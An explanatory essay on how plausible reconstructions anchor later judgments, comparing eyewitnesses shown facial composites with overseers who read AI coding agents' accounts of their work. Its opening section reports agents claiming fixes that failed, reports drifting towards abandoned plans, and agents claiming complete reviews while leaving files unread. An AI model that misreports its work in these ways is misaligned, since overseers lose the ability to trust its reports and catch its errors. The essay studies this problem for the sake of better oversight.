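# How plausible AI reconstructions anchor and distort human overseers' judgments

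## How an account seen early can shape a later judgment

People who judge evidence often see someone else's account of it first. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how this affects eyewitnesses, using misleading questions, false news reports and police likenesses of suspects. People responsible for checking AI systems are now in the same situation, because they often read the AI's account of its work before looking at the work itself.

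In the police version, two people see a robbery. Witness A works with a police artist to make a *facial composite*, a likeness of the suspect's face that an artist or a computer program makes from a witness's description or choices. The police publish it, and witness B sees it in the news. Later, the police show B a *lineup*, a set of faces containing one suspect and several people known to be innocent, called *fillers*. *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?* (Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case to explain the danger. If the composite happens to resemble an innocent man, someone may report him to the police because of it, and B may then pick him from the lineup for the same reason. A court would see two pieces of evidence against him when there is really only one. Researchers call B's error a *mix-up*, which means picking an innocent lineup member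 because he or she resembles a misleading composite. It can happen whether the lineup contains the person the witness saw (*target-present*) or not (*target-absent*).

In the AI version, a software developer gives a task to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, and later returns to a message describing what it did, with the full log available. The developer is an *overseer*, a person whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output or conduct is correct, safe or acceptable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a developer had complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The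 agent looked again only when challenged, and found that its routine discarded every database instruction because each chunk of instructions began with a comment. A reviewer who read the agent's message and then opened the log would have found the edits it described, even though the claim that they solved the problem was false.

### Reconstructions and records

The composite and the agent's message are both *reconstructions*, which are accounts or images that a person or a system builds from partial evidence and presents as what the original was like. A record, such as camera footage or a command log, can also have gaps, but it leaves them empty. The maker of a reconstruction tends to fill the gaps with what is likely, without marking which parts were filled in. For example, if A never noticed the robber's hairline, A has to guess one to complete the face, and people who see the composite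 can't tell which features A remembered and which A guessed.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, make the same distinction for coding agents. An agent writes a plan before it acts and a report afterwards, while the software around it logs each action as it happens. Across 5,851 real sessions, the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report leaned towards the plan. Agents can also misreport their work more directly. In the tests behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In most of the incomplete runs (59–96%, depending on the model), they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

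How often such accounts are wrong depends a good deal on what counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked only for clear mismatches between a code change and the agent's description of it, and found them in 1.7% of 23,247 cases. Most accounts had no errors by either measure, which is partly why the faulty ones are hard to spot.

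An early account can distort a judgment by changing what a person remembers, setting a starting point from which they adjust too little, or steering their search for evidence. It helps to distinguish these effects because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Changed memory

The *misinformation effect* is the change in a person's memory of an event caused by false information encountered afterwards. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) traces it to experiments in the early 1970s. In one, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. People who heard "smashed" gave higher estimates and, a week later, were more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none.

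Psychologists have suggested that the new information may merge with the old memory or overwrite it, or that both memories may survive while the person loses track of which came from where. This last error is known as source confusion or source-monitoring failure. Sporer and colleagues explain why a composite can easily cause it. B saw the robber once, perhaps briefly, but may have seen the composite several times and more recently. At the lineup one face feels familiar, and B assumes this is because it is the robber's.

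Delay makes people more susceptible to a false detail, because they have only a faded memory to check it against. A 2014 meta-analysis that Loftus and colleagues cite found that warning people after they had encountered the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, though in some of the studies the warning made no difference.

This route probably matters less for an overseer, who can reopen the log, than for a witness like B, who cannot look at the robber again. It matters more when the overseer judges from memory, for instance after watching a session live or reading a long log earlier in the day.

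### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the pull of a value or answer seen first on a judgment made later, and it doesn't require a false memory. In the standard demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get an arbitrary number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

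People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little. A reviewer runs a similar risk when they read the opening of a long log, find no problems and extrapolate to the rest.

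Any movement towards the wheel's number was an error, because the wheel carried no information about Africa. An AI's answer usually carries information about the truth, so moving towards it is often right. Evidence that people shift towards an AI's answer therefore does not by itself show that the answer has distorted their judgment.

One possible remedy is a *judge-first protocol*, in which the overseer records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. The answer therefore cannot influence the recorded judgment, although the overseer may still revise it afterwards.

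### Biased search

An account also affects what its reader notices. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe confirmation bias as the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and undervalue what conflicts with it. They describe automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it is not. In one of their experiments, people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

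An account seen early can distort a reviewer's judgment even when the reviewer makes no error of memory or arithmetic. A reviewer who checks each claim in an agent's report against the log may find every claim correct, yet will have examined only the small share of actions that the report mentions. The reviewer will miss any mistake among the other actions, and will be more confident after checking than before. *Evidence-only assistance* is meant to address this problem by having the AI show search results and quoted sources without offering reasoning or a verdict. The AI still chooses what to show, so its choices can skew the search.

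### The response criterion

Some changes in judgment look like lost accuracy and are something else. A person deciding whether a face is the robber's, or whether an output is wrong, brings two things to the task. One is the ability to tell the two cases apart, which psychologists call sensitivity. The other is the *response criterion*: how sure the person must feel before choosing. Signal detection theory, the standard way of separating them, uses two rates. For an overseer, the hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that he or she rejects, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs that he or she rejects. Then

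- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the overseer separates good work from bad more cleanly. A higher *c* means that he or she wants more evidence of a fault before rejecting.

In a 2005 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Sporer and colleagues discuss, 50% of people who had viewed another person's composite picked nobody from the lineup, compared with 10% of those who had not. In both groups, 6% picked a filler. The composite may have damaged people's memory, or it may have made them doubt themselves and choose less readily. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every lineup in that comparison included the target, so declining to choose was always a mistake. In a lineup without the target, the same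 caution would have produced correct answers.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explicitly treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), people given AI recommendations on word puzzles did not differ reliably from an unaided group in accuracy or sensitivity, but they needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Judgments can also shift towards distrust. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI models as the overseers and found that more elaborate accounts of checking led some models to reject more correct work.

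### Measuring the distortion

A reviewer who judges badly after reading an account might have judged badly anyway, so an experiment needs a control group that never sees the account. It also needs to separate the results for right and wrong accounts, because a good likeness or a correct answer should help, and averaging all the results together can hide the harm from wrong accounts. Several older studies of facial composites pooled people who saw no composite with people who saw a good one, which made these effects harder to distinguish.

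An invented example shows how much it matters to separate results for right and wrong outputs. An AI system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and attaches a fluent account to each, explaining why it is right. Without the accounts, a reviewer judges 70% of each kind correctly. With them, the reviewer judges 95% of the right outputs correctly, but only 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with the AI's account |
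|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 70 | 82 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0 | 1.08 |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but oversight gets worse because 14 errors now get past the reviewer, up from 6. The reviewer's accuracy on the wrong outputs falls from 70% to 30%. This is *over-reliance*, which means doing worse with AI help than without it on items the AI gets wrong. The reviewer also still rejects 4 right outputs. This is *under-reliance*, which means still answering wrongly on items where the AI's help was right. The last two rows show that the reviewer tells good work from bad about as well as before, but now needs far more reason to reject anything.

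Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here because somebody who approved all 100 outputs unread would score 80 and catch no errors. The account spares the reviewer 20 false rejections but lets through 8 more errors, so it does more harm than good if a missed error is more than two and a half times as harmful as a false rejection. With the same reviewer, the gain in accuracy disappears if fewer than about 62 outputs in 100 are right. *Confidence-based routing* is meant to avoid the trade-off between false rejections and missed errors by accepting the AI's judgment where its confidence is high and using human judgments elsewhere.

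The example exaggerates, but the same pattern appears on a much smaller scale in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). The study compared people with and without AI advice across ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. Its estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by between five and six percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about five where the AI was wrong.

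### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether seeing a facial composite makes witnesses worse at identifying the culprit later. Sporer and colleagues found only ten experiments in which people saw a composite made by someone else. On average, misleading composites reduced correct identifications, but some of the larger experiments found no effect. Few of the ten used lineups without the culprit, which would show whether innocent people are at risk.

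The second question is whether AI accounts harm overseers. There is evidence that people check less well, or feel surer than they should, once they have seen a fluent answer. But the answer is usually right, and there are signs that people rely on it too little. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people accepted correct AI advice that contradicted their own view only 34% of the time.

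## Evidence that seeing a false likeness harms face recognition

Psychologists study how composites affect witnesses with a three-stage experiment. People first see a stranger's face in a photograph, a film or a staged crime. After a delay, some of them view a composite of the face made by someone else, and in some studies others build their own. A control group does an unrelated task or describes the face in words. Later, everyone tries to pick the original face out of a lineup. The experimenters know who the right person is, so they can count correct picks, picks of innocent people and refusals to choose anyone. In the robbery example, witness A built a composite and witness B viewed it. Building and viewing may affect memory differently, so the better experiments test them separately.

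### A false moustache

The clearest sign that a composite can lead people to a particular wrong face comes from a 1985 experiment by Jenkins and Davies, which Sporer and colleagues review. People watched a film of a shoplifter. Some then saw an accurate composite of the thief, assembled by an experienced operator using Photofit, a kit of photographed facial features. Others saw a misleading composite with an added moustache or a different hairstyle, and the rest saw none. The lineup included the thief and eleven fillers, three of whom had the misleading feature.

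Of the people who had seen an accurate composite or none, 39.7% picked the thief, and nobody picked an innocent filler with the false feature. Of those who had seen a misleading composite, 12.0% picked the thief and 41.0% picked a filler with the false feature. The effect was about as large 20 minutes after the film as it was two or seven days after.

A stricter response criterion can't explain this result, because people who had only become more cautious would have picked fewer faces of every kind. These people instead shifted their choices towards three specific wrong faces that nobody in the control group found plausible.

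It is less clear that their memories had changed. Someone who remembered the thief only vaguely might have trusted the picture and looked for a man with a moustache. Sporer and colleagues suggest that a witness whose own memory has faded may cling to a composite even if it is partly wrong. The innocent man faces the same risk either way, but the cause matters for prevention. A warning that the picture may be wrong gives people a reason to stop trusting it, but can't restore a lost memory.

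Davies and Jenkins (later Gibling) ran three more lineup experiments of this kind and found smaller effects in the same direction. Correct picks fell by 10 to 18 percentage points, and 23% to 30% of the people who saw a misleading composite made a mix-up. In one experiment, the harm was greater among people who had seen the thief for 50 seconds than among those who had seen him for 140.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical police composite. People rely heavily on hair and moustaches when they try to recognise a stranger, and most real composites have less conspicuous errors. The experimenters also made sure that the lineup contained people who matched the error. But the police can do the same by accident if they find their suspect by looking for someone who resembles the composite.

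### From 84% to 44%

Wells, Charman and Olson (2005), in *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance*, used composites with the errors that people naturally make. Their first experiment had 150 participants and 50 faces, so its results don't depend on the peculiarities of one face. Each participant studied a photograph for three minutes while rating the person on ten traits, such as intelligence and warmth, a task that usually helps people remember a face. The participant then described the face in words.

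The control group then went home. A second group built composites with FACES, a computer program in which the user picks eyes, noses and other features from a library. The experimenters paired each member of a third group with a builder and showed that member the builder's composite. Two days later, everyone saw a lineup of six photographs. It always contained the original face, although the instructions warned that it might not.

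In the control group, 84% picked the right face from the lineup, compared with 44% of those who had viewed another person's composite and only 10% of those who had built one. The composites were poor likenesses, and people in a pilot study matched them to the correct face only 25% of the time. Participants did better at the lineup when the composite was a better likeness.

Viewing a composite also weakened the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy, which was .59 in the control group and .12 among viewers. If the same thing happens in real cases, courts have much less reason to trust a witness for being confident when that witness has viewed a composite.

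Some of that fall may have happened because more people refused to pick anyone. Half of the viewers refused, compared with a tenth of the control group. An earlier meta-analysis of 30 studies, which Sporer and colleagues cite, found that confidence and accuracy had an average correlation of .37 among people who picked someone and .12 among those who refused, so the overall correlation would probably have dropped anyway. In two 1994 experiments, Franzen and Sporer looked separately at people who picked someone. In one, the correlation was .42 in the control group and .12 after a misleading composite. In the other, it was .00 and .17, so it isn't certain that composites make confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

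### Damaged memory or greater caution

People who saw the false likeness picked fillers no more often than the control group did. They made fewer correct picks, and nearly all of that drop was matched by a rise in refusals to pick anyone. Either damaged memory or greater caution could explain the extra refusals.

Dumbell (2008), in *Face composite production effects on witness memory*, explains how a second question can separate lost memory from caution. The experimenter asks everyone who refused to choose a face which one they would pick if they had to. People who have lost the memory can only guess, and will be right about one time in six, while those who were just being cautious will usually pick the right face. Clare and Lewandowsky (2004) studied a related problem, whether describing a face makes it harder to recognise, and found harm only when people could refuse to choose.

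Wells and colleagues asked this second question. In a University of Cape Town thesis, *'It's the Thought that Counts'*, Kempen (2009) reports that viewers were then right 82% of the time and builders 30%. The 82% must cover all 50 viewers, since 82% of the 25 who had refused is not a whole number. So 41 viewers chose the right face, 22 at the first attempt and 19 after first refusing.

Kempen also repeated the experiment with 124 students. They saw the face for only five seconds, because an earlier attempt with three minutes had produced almost perfect scores. The lineup photographs now showed the faces from a different angle, so that the students couldn't just match the pictures.

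| | Correct at first | Picked a filler | Refused | Correct when they had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues: control | 84% | 6% | 10% | between 84% and 94% |
| Viewed a composite | 44% | 6% | 50% | 82% |
| Built a composite | 10% | 30% | 58% | 30% |
| Kempen: control | 65% | 12% | 23% | 74% |
| Viewed a composite | 37% | 11% | 53% | 61% |
| Built a composite | 44% | 7% | 49% | 74% |

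Kempen does not report how Wells and colleagues' control group scored when everyone had to choose. Only 10% of that group had refused at first, so its final score was between 84%, if everyone who had refused then chose wrongly, and 94%, if they all chose correctly. Viewers therefore scored 2 to 12 points lower than the control group when everyone had to choose, compared with 40 points lower at the first attempt. On these figures, at least 28 of the 40 points came from caution.

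Kempen's viewers show a similar pattern, with a gap of 28 points at the first attempt and 14 when everyone had to choose. The remaining 14 points could be real memory damage, but the groups had only 38 and 43 people. By a standard test of two proportions, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if there were no true effect. The target also stood out too much in two of the six lineups, although viewers still did significantly worse at the first attempt after Kempen removed those two lineups. Many of the fillers were so implausible that the lineups worked, on average, as if they had fewer than three faces.

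Kempen's students also saw a lineup without the target, straight after the first one. Of the 38 who had viewed a composite, 5 picked someone, compared with 2 of the 43 people in the control group. The numbers are too small to show that viewing a composite makes false picks more common, but they give no sign that it reduces them, as it should if it only made people more cautious.

The extra caution harms an investigation even if the witness's memory survives. A witness who says that the culprit isn't in a police lineup may never be asked the follow-up question, yet 19 of the 25 viewers who refused to pick anyone in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could have picked the right face.

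The builders' results are harder to reconcile. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, builders scored only 30% even when they had to choose, so caution can't explain their low score. In the team's second experiment, which used 200 people and a video of a simulated crime, correct picks also fell steeply, from 60% to 18%. When the culprit was absent, 26% of builders picked an innocent person, compared with 20% of the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. In Kempen's experiment, however, builders who had to choose did exactly as well as the control group. Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021), in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, combined 23 studies of building and found no significant effect overall.

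### When the composite is one of the choices

A forced choice can miss some kinds of damage. Neither Wells and colleagues nor Kempen chose fillers who resembled the composites, so a viewer's memory could have shifted partway towards the composite and the original face might still have been the closest match in the lineup. For the same reason, the low share of viewers who picked a filler (6%) doesn't rule out such a shift.

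Topp-Manriquez and colleagues (2016), in *Facial composites and the misinformation effect*, dealt with this by including the composite among the choices. They showed 240 people a face for a minute, and half of the group then built a composite of it. Over the following week, people saw a composite once, twice or not at all. Builders saw their own, while the others saw one made by a builder they had been paired with.

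At the end of the week, each person chose from six images: the original face, the composite and four blends of the two in different proportions. People who had built a composite chose the original less often than those who hadn't, and were more likely to choose a blend. People who had only viewed a composite showed a similar effect. Everyone had to choose an image, so greater reluctance to choose can't explain the errors.

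This is the best evidence that viewing a composite changes the remembered face, but it is easy to overinterpret. Every wrong image in the lineup contained some of the composite, so a person with a weak but uncontaminated memory would also have made errors that looked like blending. The errors therefore suggest blending only if people who had seen a composite made more of them than people who hadn't. Kempen's second experiment used a similar lineup with 81 students, and only 29% of viewers and 23% of builders chose the original face. It had no control group, so we can't tell how hard the task was to begin with.

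The evidence that building a likeness harms recognition is also weaker than it first appears. Tredoux and colleagues list Topp-Manriquez among several studies that suggested such harm, but report that only the results of Wells and colleagues were statistically significant.

### The average over ten experiments

Sporer and colleagues averaged the results of the ten experiments they could find on viewing composites. When the culprit was in the lineup, 51.6% of people in the comparison groups picked the culprit, compared with 37.5% of those who had seen a misleading composite. Mistaken identifications rose from 2.7% to 24.1%, but the higher figure comes from only six experiments and the lower one from only five of those.

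These averages are unweighted, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one, and they have no margin of error. The reviewers had planned a meta-analysis, which would have given more weight to the more precise results, but they decided it would be indefensible. There were few studies, and several had pooled their comparison groups. Several also did not report exact percentages or group sizes, and the original researchers no longer had the data. For two experiments, the reviewers had to measure the percentages from scanned graphs.

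Correct picks fell by 14 points on average, but by about 9 without the experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kempen, whose viewers often recognised the face but refused to choose it. Neither experiment contributes to the figures for mix-ups. Four of the six experiments that do are by Davies and Jenkins, who used false moustaches and altered hair. In the other two, 12% and 13% of people who saw a misleading composite made a mix-up, compared with 2% and 5% of those who didn't.

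An innocent suspect is in most danger when the culprit is absent from the lineup, but the evidence for this situation is the most limited. The average rate of mistaken identifications rose from 11.0% to 21.7% across three experiments, but their results conflicted. The rate rose by 28 percentage points in one experiment and fell by 10 in another.

There is strong evidence that composites contaminate witnesses in one situation, when a composite has a conspicuous false feature and an innocent person in the lineup shares it. There is also good evidence that an ordinary, poor composite makes people less willing to choose someone from a lineup, but weaker evidence that it damages their memory of the face.

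### A composite that leads to the wrong man

A composite can also help to convict an innocent person without changing any witness's memory. After nine-year-old Dawn Hamilton was murdered in Maryland in the summer of 1984, the police released a composite of the man they were looking for, and Kirk Bloodsworth became a suspect because he looked like it (Vredeveldt and Tredoux, 2022, *Composite communication*). Someone identified him from the sketch on television, and an anonymous caller told the police that Bloodsworth had been with the girl that day (Innocence Project, *Kirk Bloodsworth*).

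The written description should have counted against identifying Bloodsworth. Witnesses had described a skinny, tanned man six feet five inches tall with curly blond hair, but Bloodsworth was about six feet tall, had red hair and weighed well over 200 pounds. A jury convicted him in 1985 and a judge sentenced him to death. Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction the next year because the state had withheld evidence, but a second jury convicted him again. DNA tests cleared him in 1993, after almost nine years in prison.

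Bloodsworth could have become a suspect through the composite without anyone's memory failing. The person who recognised him in the sketch may have been right that he looked like it. When millions of people see a composite, some of them will know a man who resembles it, whether or not it resembles the culprit. Vredeveldt and Tredoux report that after British newspapers printed a composite of the serial killer known as the Yorkshire Ripper, the list of suspects grew to more than 17,000 names.

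The early likeness may also have affected how the police treated later evidence. In a 2015 talk to students, reported in The Cornell Daily Sun's *First American on Death Row Exonerated by DNA Addresses Students*, Bloodsworth said that two boys had worked on the composite together when they should have worked separately, and that officials then removed the moustache because they thought it made the man look "too Asian". He also said that the police disregarded a different composite, made with another witness's help, because it didn't match the first. This is the account of the man who was wrongly convicted, but if it is right, the police judged new evidence by whether it agreed with a picture they had altered, which would be confirmation bias and doesn't require a false memory.

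Five witnesses testified that they had seen Bloodsworth with the girl. Two of them had failed to pick him out of a lineup, but had seen him on television after the crime. The television footage may have made him familiar to them, but it showed Bloodsworth himself, so the case is poor evidence that viewing a composite distorts memory.

It is hard to say how often composites contribute to wrongful convictions. In 2018 the Innocence Project reported that eyewitness misidentification played a part in 69% of 367 cases, and that 27% of those misidentification cases involved a composite sketch. Tredoux and colleagues point out that such figures can't show that the sketches caused the errors. The police may use sketches most in cases where they have little other evidence.

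In 2003 a DNA match led prosecutors to the real killer, Kimberly Ruffner. He was a known sexual offender who had lived near the scene, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *True murderer gets life 11 years after death row inmate is freed*. Witness to Innocence's *Kirk Bloodsworth* reports that he was five feet six, almost a foot shorter than the man the witnesses had described.

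## Evidence that the harm is limited or absent

Most experiments suggest that facial composites harm witnesses' memories less than Wells and colleagues' 2005 results implied. The evidence is strongest for people who build a composite. There are fewer experiments on people who only view one, and their results conflict more.

### Twenty-three studies of building a composite

Tredoux and colleagues looked for every experiment that compared people who had built a composite with a control group. They found 23 studies with 2,276 participants, and took 56 results from them. Ten of the studies were unpublished. Including them mattered because journals tend to reject experiments that find no effect, so published studies alone can make an effect look larger than it is.

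The team measured the effect with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if 75% of a group pick the culprit, the odds are 3 to 1. Each ratio in the table is the builders' odds divided by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and anything lower means that builders made that choice less often. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

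| | Builders | Control | Odds ratio, all studies | Odds ratio without Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 62% | 66% | 0.67 (0.41 to 1.11) | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40) |
| Picked a filler, culprit present | 12% | 14% | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.49) | 0.71 (0.51 to 1.00) |
| Picked anyone, culprit absent | 29% | 30% | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.28) | not an outlier |

None of the ratios for the full set of studies differs significantly from 1. The builders' lower odds of a correct pick (a ratio of 0.67) come almost entirely from the two experiments by Wells and colleagues. In the first, 84% of the control group picked the right face (odds of 5.25 to 1), compared with 10% of the builders (1 to 9), so the control group's odds were about 47 times the builders'. Without the two experiments, the average effect on correct picks disappears, and builders pick slightly fewer fillers than the control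 group, a barely significant difference.

### Leaving out the 2005 results

Dropping results after seeing their effect on an average is risky, but Tredoux and colleagues had statistical grounds for it, because eight tests marked the two experiments as outliers. The remaining studies also agreed much better. The share of variation between studies that seemed to reflect real differences rather than chance fell from about 74% to 34% when the two experiments were excluded, and chance alone could explain the variation among the remaining studies.

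The team had less success explaining why the results were so unusual. In the experiment with the 47-to-1 ratio, the lineup used the same photographs that people had studied, so they could recognise a picture without knowing the face. The three minutes of study were also unusually long, as the median across all the studies was 16 seconds. Both features could explain why the control group did so well, but not why the builders did so badly.

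In 2007 Maskow and colleagues closely repeated the 2005 experiment, with the same three minutes of study and 120 people. All of the control group and 98% of the builders picked the right face. Scores this high could hide a small harm, but not a fall as steep as the one in 2005. The replication is unpublished, and it is not fully independent of the meta-analysis because Tredoux worked on both. It is still a good reason to doubt that the 2005 figures are typical.

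The average harm is not statistically significant with or without the 2005 results, but the data are consistent with a much larger harm when those results are included. Suppose that 66% of a control group would pick the culprit. The confidence interval for builders would then be 44% to 68% with all the studies included, and 59% to 73% without the 2005 experiments. The case against a large average effect therefore depends on excluding the 2005 results, and even then a drop of several percentage points remains possible.

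### A possible benefit, and what happens to it over time

*A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) found that building a composite helps people recognise a face. It mainly examined whether describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise, but it also combined the few studies of composites that then existed. Tredoux and colleagues report that, in this analysis, people who built a composite were 1.56 times more likely than the control group to pick the right face. The analysis predates the experiments by Wells and colleagues, so it does not include them.

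Building a facial composite might help because it makes people go over the face in their minds. In a 2014 experiment by Davis, Gibson and Solomon, which the later meta-analysis includes, 67% of people who built a composite picked the right person from a lineup, compared with 45% of the control group. But they started building straight after seeing the face, and the lineup followed about 35 minutes later. Mauldin and Laughery had found in 1981 that the benefit shrank as the delay before the lineup grew.

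Participants in the experiments waited a median of eight minutes before building a composite, but real witnesses usually wait a day or two. Most of the builders were also students with little training in the software, whereas in most police forces a trained operator works with the witness. Two studies came closer to police practice.

Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Facial Composite Construction on Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, staged a live crime in an experiment that involved trained police officers. Some witnesses built a facial composite soon afterwards, and witnesses saw a lineup about five weeks later. Building a composite made no significant difference to identification accuracy. When the lineup included the culprit, 70% of the builders and 63% of the control group picked the right person, but the experiment was small and only 37 people saw such a lineup.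 A laboratory experiment by the same team also found no significant difference.

The other study, *Advances in Facial Composite Technology, Utilizing Holistic Construction* (2019), was much larger. Researchers at the Open University and VU University Amsterdam showed 245 people a film of a thief taking a phone from a jacket in an unlocked office. About two days later, everyone described the thief, and two-thirds then built a composite with a trained operator. Participants viewed a lineup an average of 20 days after that. It had nine photographs, none taken from the film, and for about half the participants it did not include the thief.

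Between 57.5% and 72.5% of each group made the right decision, and the builders did slightly but not significantly better than the control group. Confidence tracked accuracy about as well among builders as among everyone else. The researchers also tested whether the groups were similar enough to count as equivalent, treating any association weaker than 0.3 as negligible, where 0 means no association. This limit is generous, because two equal-sized groups that scored 65% and 35% would have an association of exactly 0.3. The upper limits on the association were 0.13 with the thief present and 0.20 with the thief absent. An association of 0.20 could still mean 60% in one group and 40% in the other, so the study rules out a large effect more convincingly than a moderate one.

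Children may be an exception. Davis, Thorniley and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic Facial Composite Construction and Subsequent Lineup Identification Accuracy*, compared adults with children aged 6 to 11. Building a composite did not affect how often adults picked the right man from a lineup, but children who built one picked him less often than children who didn't. The children's composites were also poorer likenesses, and earlier research had found that new information interferes with children's memories more than with adults'. Only 66 children took part, and the meta-analysis appears to include only the adults from this study.

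### Why a poor likeness might do no harm

Building a bad likeness of a face usually has little effect on memory, which is surprising given the misinformation effect. Tredoux and colleagues suggest that people don't confuse the composite with the face they saw because most composites don't look like real faces. Someone who remembers a slightly wrong-looking picture can tell that it isn't a memory of the actual person. False information generally has little effect on people who notice that it conflicts with what they saw, and a person who spends half an hour adjusting a face has plenty of time to notice.

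If this is the reason, more realistic composites should do more harm. The study at the Open University partly tests this. Half of its builders used E-FIT, which assembles a face from separate features. The rest used EFIT-V, which shows nine whole faces. The builder picks the closest, and the program generates nine more from that choice, until one looks right. EFIT-V pictures look much more like photographs, and judges who knew the thieves also rated them as better likenesses, at 5.0 out of 10 compared with 4.1. EFIT-V users did no worse at the lineup than E-FIT users, so realism doesn't seem to do harm by itself, at least when the picture is also more accurate.

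Sporer and colleagues found no comparable experiment in which people viewed a composite from one of these newer systems. This gap matters for applying the research to AI, because an overseer who reads an AI's account is in the position of witness B, and a fluent account doesn't look artificial the way an old police composite does.

### Viewing someone else's composite

Dekle (2006), reviewed by Sporer and colleagues, found no significant harm from viewing a composite. People watched slides of a staged theft and wrote a description of the thief. The next day, some saw one of two composites made by a police detective. One resembled an innocent lineup member more than it did the thief, while the other resembled all the lineup members about equally. A day later, people saw either a six-person lineup or a *showup*, in which the witness sees one person and says whether it is the culprit.

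When the lineup included the thief, 39% of the people who had viewed the misleading composite picked the thief, compared with 45% of the others. When the thief was absent, the groups rejected the lineup about equally often. In a showup with an innocent person who resembled the misleading composite, 9% of those who had viewed the composite falsely identified that person, compared with 19% of the others, which is the opposite of what a contaminated memory would produce.

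Sporer and colleagues say the experiment had high statistical power, but it split its participants among many conditions. Only 62 people contributed to the comparison of 39% and 45%, so a true fall of 20 points could easily have gone undetected.

Franzen and Sporer ran two experiments in 1994 that were better suited to detecting mix-ups. People watched a film and later saw an accurate composite, a misleading one or none. Every lineup had six faces, including one innocent person who resembled the misleading composite. The faces all closely resembled the culprit in one experiment and were more varied in the other. The table combines the people who saw an accurate composite with those who saw none, because the two groups did equally well.

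| | Accurate or no composite | Misleading composite |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar faces:** picked the culprit | 39% | 56% |
| Mix-ups, culprit present | 2% | 12% |
| Mix-ups, culprit absent | 2% | 16% |
| **Varied faces:** picked the culprit | 49% | 50% |
| Mix-ups, culprit present | 5% | 13% |
| Mix-ups, culprit absent | 12% | 40% |

Misleading composites did not reduce correct picks in either of Franzen and Sporer's experiments. The 17-point rise with similar faces was not statistically significant. Counting only correct picks would have made the composites look harmless.

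But when the faces were varied and the culprit was absent, 40% of people who had seen the misleading composite picked the innocent lookalike, compared with 11.9% in the other groups. These percentages imply counts of 12 out of 30 and 7 out of 59. By a standard test, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the composite had no effect. Greater caution can't explain the difference either, because people who had seen the misleading composite rejected the lineup less often (40% compared with 64%).

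These people could apparently still recognise the culprit when he was in the lineup, but when he wasn't, many of them chose the man who looked like the picture. This is the most worrying result in the research on viewing. Dekle's experiment and the one with similar faces are the only other viewing experiments that used lineups without the culprit.

### When harm appears

These results may conflict because composites do harm only under certain conditions. The best-supported condition is that the composite is misleading. People who saw an accurate composite did no better or worse than people who saw none, both at lineups and when answering questions about the person's features. There is therefore little sign that an accurate composite refreshes a viewer's memory.

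An innocent man who resembles the composite also stands out less if the other lineup members all look like the culprit. Sporer and colleagues report that mix-ups were nearly half as common in lineups of similar faces. This is useful to the police because they can choose the other lineup members, even though they can't control what a witness has seen in the news.

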